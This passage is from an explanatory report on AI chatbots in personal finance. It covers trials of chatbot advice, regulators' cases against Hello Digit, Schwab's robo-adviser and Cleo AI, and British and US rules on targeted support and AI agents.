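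Agreement with the misconception fell by 54 points when replies matched the person's level and by 67 when they were above it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.127). It fell by only 26 points when replies were below the person's level. People who got these simpler replies also found the chatbot less competent, convincing and useful.

The groups in the third study might have ranked in the same order even if the level of the replies had made no difference. With seven levels and a minimum gap of three, only people who rated themselves average or better could get replies pitched too low, and only those who rated themselves average or worse could get replies pitched too high. In the first study, where everyone got the same kind of reply, people who rated themselves below average changed their beliefs by 23 points more than people who rated themselves above average.

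The published equations adjust for the strength of the initial belief but not for sophistication. If the matched group were split evenly between less and more sophisticated people, that mix alone could produce a gap of about 11 points in each direction. The observed gaps were 13 points for the complex replies and 29 for the simple ones. Replies that are too simple probably persuade people less, but by a smaller margin than the study reports.

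The study can't show that simple language fails the people who know least, because none of them could get a reply below their level. But complex replies changed their minds at least as well as replies matched to their level, even though someone who claimed to know almost nothing about investing could get a reply about expense ratios or something harder. They can hardly have followed every argument, so they were probably deferring to a chatbot that sounded expert. In the first study, people with less financial sophistication also found the chatbot more credible. This deference is useful when the chatbot is right, but it is troubling because they would probably defer just as readily to a chatbot that was wrong or had something to sell.

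Sophistication here means how much people think they know, which earlier surveys found to be a poor guide to what they do know. A chatbot that asks users to rate themselves could give overconfident users explanations they can't follow. Asking users to explain a point back would be a better way to choose the level of explanation.

A chatbot can use plain language without losing credibility. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, participants rated the financial planner's style above the AI style for both readability (by 0.47 standard deviations) and the source's knowledge (by 0.20). They also found the online forum's style easier to read than the AI style, by 0.53 standard deviations, but thought the forum source was less knowledgeable. Participants only read the advice, so results might differ in a conversation.

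### Five minutes with an assistant about inflation

People who expect prices to rise may not know what to do about it. If a fridge will cost 6% more next year and savings earn 3%, buying the fridge now makes sense. But if wages won't keep up with prices, spending less may make more sense. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) tested whether an AI assistant changes how people act on such expectations.

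A trial surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group learned the actual rate of past inflation. Another had a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither. The trial's registration, *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* (2026), planned for two groups of 750 people and two of 1,250.

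With four groups, the researchers can separate the effect of the conversation on spending in general from its effect on how people respond to inflation news:

effect on the response to news = (both − conversation only) − (news only − neither)

In an invented example, people plan to spend an average of $3,000 a month with neither the news nor the conversation, $3,030 with only the news, $2,940 with only the conversation and $2,930 with both. The news raises planned spending by $30 among people who had no conversation and lowers it by $10 among those who did, so the conversation changes the response to the news by −$40. The conversation also lowers planned spending by $60 among people who got no news.

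Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. The conversation left people's uncertainty, explanations of inflation and understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

The two chatbots had different purposes, which may explain much of the difference in what people learned. Ross and colleagues' chatbot used prepared arguments to change one belief, which the researchers then measured. Gorodnichenko and Heil's participants could ask about their own concerns, and few people who want help with a grocery bill also want to learn economics. A participant could have learned something useful about their own budget without doing any better on questions about economic concepts.

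Neither trial shows that talking to a chatbot makes people more competent with money. The first changed participants' beliefs but didn't measure their financial behaviour. In the second, participants behaved differently but their understanding didn't change, much as users of the British debt tool made better choices without learning to make them alone. Someone who spends less because an assistant suggested it may need to ask again when their circumstances change.

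People can also enjoy a conversation that has no effect on what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither had a detectable effect on how much they gave. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. There is also no correct amount to give to charity, so people may have had less reason to change their minds than they would about a debt.

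### When there is nothing left to cut

People can follow advice to spend less only if they have something to cut. A household with $2,400 a month after tax might spend $1,450 on rent, $450 on food, $350 on utilities and transport, and $120 on minimum debt payments, which leaves $30. If an assistant suggests cutting spending by 5%, the household has to save about $119, which is more than a quarter of its food budget if nothing else can shrink. A household that spends $8,000 a month, including $2,000 on restaurants, trips and subscriptions, could save 5% by cutting those extras by a fifth.

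The first household needs more income or lower fixed costs. An assistant could check which benefits it can claim, whether its energy supplier has a hardship scheme and whether a creditor would accept smaller payments. But the assistant can't tell which household is asking from a question such as "how do I cope with rising prices?" Choukhmane and colleagues found that advice varied with the financial literacy of the person writing the prompt, so an assistant that waits for users to offer the right facts may serve some of them badly. It could ask how much money is left after rent, food and bills before recommending any cuts.

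Gorodnichenko and Heil's explanation, that people don't know how to act on what they expect, is therefore probably incomplete. Guidance might help somebody who hasn't seen why inflation matters, but it can't free up money for somebody who already spends everything on essentials.

Unsuitable advice could also make people feel less in control. Being told to cut back could sound, to someone who has already given up everything but essentials, much like the instruction "to get control" that Paula, the Norwegian debtor, kept hearing.

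### Help with a real task

In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on a task with real money at stake. American homeowners can challenge their property tax bill themselves or through an agent, for instance by arguing that the authorities have overvalued their home. The researchers gave some households access to a chatbot that could help.

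Of those with access to the chatbot, 78% started a conversation. Access raised the share who filed an appeal without an agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. If the chatbot affected only people who talked to it, the increase among them was about 12 percentage points (9.1 ÷ 0.78). Based on transcripts and click records, Holz and colleagues suggest that the chatbot helped households evaluate the information they had and act on it. Filing an appeal is a more direct measure of competence than agreeing with a statement, but people can file without winning or feeling more confident.

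The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, so the chatbot may have widened the existing gap in who appeals. In the first misconception study, by contrast, people who rated themselves as less sophisticated changed their minds more. Both results could be right, because an appeal takes more time, paperwork and confidence in dealing with officials than changing an answer on a screen, and because disadvantage is not the same as low financial sophistication.

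Even the less-advantaged households in this experiment owned their homes, and Ross and colleagues' participants all had full-time jobs. Gorodnichenko and Heil recruited from Prolific, a general online panel, and did not limit their survey to people in financial need. None of these trials combined a chatbot with a debt or benefits adviser. Ross and colleagues suggest pairing chatbots with human financial educators, whom people could ask for help when the chatbot's advice doesn't fit their circumstances.

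## Enforcement cases: tools that steered or misled their users

The researchers who built the chatbots in those trials had nothing to sell. Companies that run money tools earn subscription fees, interest and transfer fees, which can tempt them into steering, or designing recommendations, defaults or screens so that users choose what benefits the company. Some go as far as mis-selling, which is selling a product through misleading claims or to someone it doesn't suit. American regulators have acted against a savings app, a robo-adviser and a cash advance app on such grounds. The regulators' documents include evidence that researchers seldom see, such as companies' internal analyses and staff messages.

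### Hello Digit: savings transfers that caused overdrafts

Hello Digit sold an automated savings app to people who had trouble saving on their own. Users paid $5 a month and gave the app access to their checking accounts. An algorithm decided when to transfer money, and how much, to an account in Hello Digit's name.

Hello Digit told users that its tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and offered a "no overdraft guarantee". It promised to repay the bank's fee if an overdraft happened anyway. The company also said the algorithm would save the "perfect amount", according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

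In August 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Hello Digit's transfers had routinely caused overdrafts and that the company had often refused to repay the fees. Users had requested repayment nearly 70,000 times since 2017. The company had also promised not to keep the interest on users' savings, but kept a significant part from mid-2017.

The CFPB fined Hello Digit $2.7 million, prohibited it from making misleading claims about the tool and ordered it to pay the reimbursement requests it had wrongly denied. The CFPB's case summary, *Hello Digit, LLC*, lists this redress as at least $68,145. At $30 a fee, that would cover about 2,270 fees, or only 3% of the number of requests. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the company often refused to pay, unless many requests were invalid or the final redress was well above the minimum.

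A savings app can be equally accurate for two customers and harm only one of them. Suppose it predicts that one customer's balance will fall to $40 just before payday and another's to $640, and it moves $25 out of each account. The forecast can be wrong by up to $60 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The bank charges $30 for an overdraft, which only the first customer risks.

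| | Predicted low point of $40 | Predicted low point of $640 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an overdraft without the transfer | 17% | 0% |
| Chance of an overdraft after the transfer | 38% | 0% |
| Average cost in fees added by the transfer | $6.25 | $0 |

The transfer costs the first customer $6.25 on average, while $25 in savings at 4% earns $1 a year. A company that checked only its average forecasting error would miss this loss, because the error is the same for both customers.

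The app could prevent the fees by never letting the predicted balance fall below $60, but it would then skip the first customer's transfer. A cautious savings app will therefore do little for people whose accounts are nearly empty before every payday, and they would still pay the $5 subscription.

### Schwab: cash that earned money for the company's bank

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser launched in March 2015, charged no advisory fee. Its advertisements also promised "no hidden fees" (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). The software kept between 6% and 29.4% of the portfolio in cash, depending on the client's plan.

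Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned on the loans and the interest it paid to clients. Schwab had told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. But its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk, according to *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American investment advisers. The commission's head of enforcement said that the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

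In June 2022, three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was gains from the conduct plus interest, and $135 million was a penalty. The companies also had to hire an independent consultant to review how they described and advertised the service.

The cost to a client depends on what the cash would otherwise have earned. For example, a $5,000 account might hold 20%, or $1,000, in cash that pays 0.5% a year.

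| Return the $1,000 would otherwise have earned | Cost of keeping it in cash for a year |
|---|---|
| 5%, from the same mix as the rest of the portfolio | $45 (0.9% of the account) |
| 3%, from bonds | $25 (0.5%) |
| −10%, in a bad year for investments | None; the client is $105 better off |

The bond comparison is probably the fairest, because swapping cash for bonds changes the risk less than swapping it for shares. On these assumptions, the client loses $25, twice the $12.50 they would pay for a service with an open fee of 0.25%. If the bank lends the $1,000 at 2.5%, it makes $20 before its costs.

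Schwab defended the design as a way to help clients get through volatile markets, in a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*. Cash does help with that, as the last row of the table illustrates. A few days before the settlement, a federal judge had dismissed a class action arguing that Schwab broke its duty to clients by holding too much cash. The SEC's case was about what Schwab told people and what it left out, so a robo-adviser could lawfully hold just as much cash if it explained how it chose the amount and who profited.

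The Schwab case is more relevant to low financial literacy than to poverty. The minimum deposit was $5,000, so Schwab's clients weren't mainly poor, and many people in financial need would need far more than 20% in cash. "No advisory fee" is easy to understand, but to notice the cost of the cash, a client would have had to compare its interest rate with the likely return on other assets and know what the bank did with the money. Few clients were likely to question the mix, since people tend to keep whatever starting mix the software proposes, as the French savings plans showed.

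### Cleo AI: the amount appeared after the payment

Cleo AI's users were much closer to financial need. Its app offers help with personal finances, but the case was about its cash advances, small sums the company takes back from the user's account around payday. In 2025 Cleo agreed to pay $17 million to settle allegations by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law on deceptive business practices. The allegations never went to trial.

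The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) follows a new user through the app. An advert promises up to $250 "today". The user links a bank account and sees two subscriptions, with the $5.99 Plus subscription already selected. An AI system scores the account and sets the size of the advance, but the app tells the user only that they are eligible for one. The app shows the amount, $70 in the FTC's example, only after the user has subscribed and paid. The user can then wait three or four working days for the money or pay another $3.99 to $9.99 for a faster transfer, which could still take until the following day.

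Cleo began advertising $250 advances in about March 2023. Between then and the FTC's investigation, 0.3% of Plus subscribers who got an advance qualified for $250, and most got less than $45. Cleo's policy limited first-time users to $100. The company also offered a $14.99 subscription with advances of up to $500, for which users had to get a Cleo credit card and have their wages paid to Cleo. Only about 0.01% of those who did received $500.

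Some versions of the subscription screen gave the true range in small print, including the $100 limit for new users. The FTC considered this inadequate because the text was easy to miss and Cleo didn't always include it. Staff seem to have known that customers were confused. One employee asked whether the app could show people the amount before taking their money, and joked about hiding in a bunker for having asked.

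The subscription and the cheapest fast transfer together cost $9.98, or 22% of a $45 advance. If the borrower repays the advance two weeks later, the fees equal a simple annual rate of about 578%, or 231% if the subscription is left out because it also covers other features. The advance could still be a good deal for someone who needs exactly $45 to avoid a $30 overdraft fee, but it is a bad one for someone who needs $200 for rent and has only about $35 of the advance left after fees.

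The complaints the FTC quoted show how little money these users had to spare. One had spent their last $6 on the subscription, found they could borrow only $20, and thought this would cover the petrol home if they skipped dinner. Another had paid to get $35 immediately because their son needed food and they needed petrol to fetch it, then learned that the money could take 24 hours. Fees for fast transfers at times made up more than a third of Cleo's annual revenue.

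Until late 2023, Cleo users who hadn't repaid an advance couldn't cancel their subscription. Someone who fell behind on a $45 advance and tried to cancel would pay another $18 in subscription fees over three months and still owe the $45. The settlement requires Cleo to state its terms clearly, get people's informed consent before charging them and make cancelling simple.

IBTimes UK's *Cleo AI Refunds* (2026) reports that the FTC arranged to send 2,124,796 refunds through PayPal from 27 October 2026, worth more than $15.8 million in total. The average refund is about $7.40, less than the price of two fast transfers. Recipients had 30 days to accept the payment. The FTC still listed the case as pending in July 2026, but the refunds suggest that the settlement has since taken effect.

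The FTC has made similar allegations against other cash advance apps. FloatMe paid $3 million, and the FTC has sent its customers two rounds of refunds. According to the FTC, Brigit's adverts promised "instant" advances of up to $250 to people living from one payday to the next, and the company agreed to pay $18 million. The National Consumer Law Center's collection of court complaints (NCLC, 2026) also includes cases brought by the federal government against Dave, by New York's attorney general against DailyPay and MoneyLion, and by the city of Baltimore against MoneyLion.

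### Bad forecasts, self-serving defaults and urgent sales

In these cases, better software would have helped only Hello Digit's users. Its algorithm misjudged how much some accounts could spare, and because it moved money automatically, users had no chance to stop a bad transfer. Automatic execution was the most effective design in the British investment experiment, but that experiment was set up so that the advice was always right, and participants weren't risking their rent money. An app could ask for approval whenever a transfer would leave the balance low, which would keep most of the convenience for other users.

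Schwab's software worked as the company intended. A more accurate algorithm would have kept portfolios even closer to a default that, the SEC found, the company had set to earn revenue. To detect this kind of steering, a regulator can ask what the default would have been if the company earned nothing from it, and look for internal analyses of that question, which customers cannot see.

When Cleo asked users to pay, it had already calculated how large an advance each of them could get. Showing that amount before the payment screen would have let them decide whether $45 was worth the price. The order of the screens mattered so much because users were in a hurry. Someone comparing pension funds can wait a day to decide, but someone who needs petrol tonight has already spent an hour linking accounts, and may pay the extra fee because starting again elsewhere would take even longer.

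These faults also call for different kinds of disclosure. Showing the amount of an advance before payment would help almost anybody. Explaining how a bank profits from cash would mostly help people who already know something about investing. A warning that transfers may cause overdrafts helps someone whose account has just been emptied only if it comes in time for them to cancel the transfer.

The companies' wrongdoing went beyond bad design. Hello Digit's algorithm was faulty, but the company also broke its promise to pay every overdraft fee the algorithm caused. Keeping that promise would have made forecasting errors cost the company money, giving it a good reason to reduce them.

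### How common the harm is

Enforcement cases can't show how common the harm is. Regulators pick cases where they expect to find wrongdoing, so the companies they pursue are not a representative sample of the industry. The number of cases also depends on how many staff a regulator has and what its leaders care about, so a low number in a given year may only reflect limited enforcement.

The published figures don't include how many users Hello Digit had, so the rate of reimbursement requests is unknown even for this one company. The 70,000 requests would amount to seven for every ten users if it had 100,000 users, but fewer than four per hundred if it had two million. Some people probably asked several times, some requests may have been unjustified, and others paid a fee without realising they could claim it back. The CFPB also doesn't report how much users saved, so the app may have left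 most of them better off while seriously harming a minority.

The 2.1 million Cleo refunds went to people who had paid for an instant advance, including any who knew about the fee and were happy to pay it, so the figure is not a count of people who were misled. The FTC included complaints in its document because they support its case. They are good evidence of how the harm happened, but not of what a typical user experienced.

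None of the three regulators measured users' financial literacy or reported results by income, so their documents don't show whether the people with the least money or knowledge lost the most. That is likely in Hello Digit's case, because small balances are easier to overdraw. The conduct is also several years old. Schwab's misleading statements ended in 2018, and Cleo changed its cancellation policy in 2023.

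### British rules on targeted support

Britain has made it easier for companies to guide customers. Since 6 April 2026, banks, pension providers and other firms authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have been able to offer "targeted support" under the FCA's *PS25/22* (2025). The law firm CMS's *Targeted support* describes this as one-off, "ready-made suggestions" for groups of customers with similar needs and situations. For example, a pension provider might suggest a lower rate of withdrawal to everyone over 60 who is on course to run out of money by 75, without examining each person's finances in the detail that full advice requires.

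One safeguard against steering is that a firm may offer targeted support only if it has reasonable grounds to think the customer will be better off with it than without it, according to the rule quoted by Investment International. But this test is easy to meet. Somebody with £20,000 in an account that pays no interest would be better off in almost any diversified fund, including an expensive one owned by the firm making the suggestion, so other rules on fair value are needed to protect customers from poor-value products.

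Targeted support covers pensions and investments, but not debts, benefits or which bill to pay first. It therefore offers little to people in financial need unless they have a pension to manage.

### Chatbots and agents in Britain

General-purpose chatbots are mostly outside the FCA's remit. In its March 2026 report on the limits of that remit, the FCA says people who ask ChatGPT or Claude about money aren't receiving regulated advice. If the answer costs them money, they can't take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service or claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which covers certain losses when a regulated firm fails. A chatbot that a company deploys specifically for financial advice probably falls within the rules. Two people could therefore get the same bad answer from the same underlying model but have different rights, depending on whose app they used.

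*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an assessment of AI in consumer finance commissioned by the FCA's board, found that about 26% of people trusted general-purpose chatbots for financial advice and that few realised the usual routes to compensation wouldn't apply. About one in five British adults were open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. Debt advice was among the areas where demand was strongest, but targeted support is unavailable there.

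Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) explains that Mills recommended that the FCA review the effects of general-purpose chatbots within three to six months, but didn't propose regulating them immediately. Chatbots now give more than general information, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports Mills's view that continuous, personal recommendations that adapt to the user may start to look like regulated advice.

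Some critics think these chatbots already give regulated advice. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, challenges the FCA's position that they don't. The article is an opinion piece in a trade magazine for financial advisers, who compete with chatbots for clients, but its question is fair. If a user gives their age, savings and plans and the chatbot names a fund to buy, the exchange resembles a meeting with an adviser, whatever the provider calls it.

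For now the FCA is relying on persuasion. In October 2026 it urged AI companies to make the limits of their chatbots' financial guidance clear and said it would fold six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Three days later, its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not call for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

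AI agents that act for the user are more likely to be covered by financial regulation. On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what the regulator expects of financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms that develop such agents. Technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, help make payments or take investment decisions for people, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). A chatbot that recommends a loan may therefore face different rules from an agent that takes one out, even though a user who trusts the chatbot could end up with the same debt.

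### Federal oversight in the United States

American agencies divide oversight of automated financial tools, and the three cases relied on laws that predate chatbots. The SEC applied the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 to Schwab's robo-adviser, so an adviser still has its duties when software picks the portfolio. The CFPB used the Consumer Financial Protection Act against Hello Digit. The FTC used its general power over unfair and deceptive practices against Cleo, along with a law on online subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels.

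These laws apply to a company's conduct, whatever technology it uses. If the maker of a general-purpose chatbot falsely advertised that its answers about debt were always right, the FTC could pursue it much as it pursued Cleo. But laws against deception do not cover all bad advice. If a chatbot warns that it can make mistakes and then tells someone to pay a credit card before the rent, the company may not have deceived anyone. The three cases also do not settle whether recommending particular investments could make a chatbot's provider an investment adviser under the 1940 Act.

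Enforcement has continued under the current administration, at least against cash advance apps. In *Cleo AI Settles with FTC for $17 Million*, the law firm Venable counts the Cleo settlement among the FTC's first after the change of government in 2025.

### Lighter rules or stricter ones

The main argument for lighter rules is that most people currently get no help. Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills, and the FCA estimates that 23 million people are underserved by advice and guidance. Baxter, in *FCA's targeted support rules set to take effect from April 2026*, reports an estimate that at least 18 million people will use targeted support within a decade. Full advice costs too much for most of them, partly because of the work the rules require for each client.

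Rules can also prevent good defaults. One in ten people in Britain have no cash savings, and some employers would like to put part of their staff's wages into savings unless the employee opts out, but the FCA acknowledges that current law prevents this. If regulators made chatbot companies liable for every answer about money, the companies might stop their chatbots from answering. Wealthy users could go back to their advisers, but someone too ashamed to tell anyone about their debts might have nowhere else to ask.

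How much accuracy to give up for wider access depends on how much harm bad advice does. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, a strictly regulated service reaches 100 and gives 95 of them good advice, while a lightly regulated one reaches 500 and gives 425 of them good advice. The second helps 330 more people and misleads 70 more. It does more good overall unless the harm from bad advice is more than about 4.7 times the benefit of good advice. The harm may well be smaller than that for someone choosing between two pension funds, but it could easily be larger for someone facing eviction. This is a reason to regulate advice about arrears more strictly than advice about investing.

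British rules have gaps near the points where people could be harmed most. The FCA's March report also describes unregulated companies that find people in debt and refer them to firms selling formal repayment arrangements. The regulator says it has very limited power to prevent harm at this stage. A debt chatbot that earned a commission for each referral would have the same incentive to steer people towards an arrangement, whether or not it suited them.

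The American cases strengthen the argument for stricter rules because they show that compensation arrives slowly when regulators act only after the harm. A Cleo employee questioned the company's claims about same-day payment in March 2021, and the refunds went out five and a half years later. A $7.40 refund in 2026 can't undo a missed rent payment. Requiring the app to show the amount of the advance before taking any money would have been more useful.

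Warnings are a cheaper option, and the FCA's request to AI companies depends on them. Cleo set a bad precedent by telling some users the truth in small print they were unlikely to read. A standard notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" doesn't help users tell which answer is wrong. Users would learn more from a specific message at the right moment. For example, when a user asks about rent arrears, the chatbot could say that a free debt adviser can negotiate with the landlord, and that the user has no right to compensation if they rely on the chatbot.

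Government rules may also matter less if technology companies settle the important questions first. Gamba and colleagues compared robo-advisers with ad blockers, recommendation systems and spam filters, and found that tools stayed closer to users' interests where people could formally challenge decisions, as they can when the SEC makes rules. They point out that an industry body now oversees the main standard for connecting AI agents to other services. Its governing board is made up of platform companies, and organisations representing users have no formal standing. The standard could affect whether a person's agent can compare loans from every lender or only from those that cooperate with the agent's maker.

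Mills also recommended a public-interest AI service to help people manage money. With no products to sell, it would have little reason to choose default settings that raise revenue or to hide a price until the user had paid. It could still give wrong answers, as GOV.UK Chat did about the winter fuel payment. People would therefore need a way to challenge an answer and get compensation if they lost money by following it.
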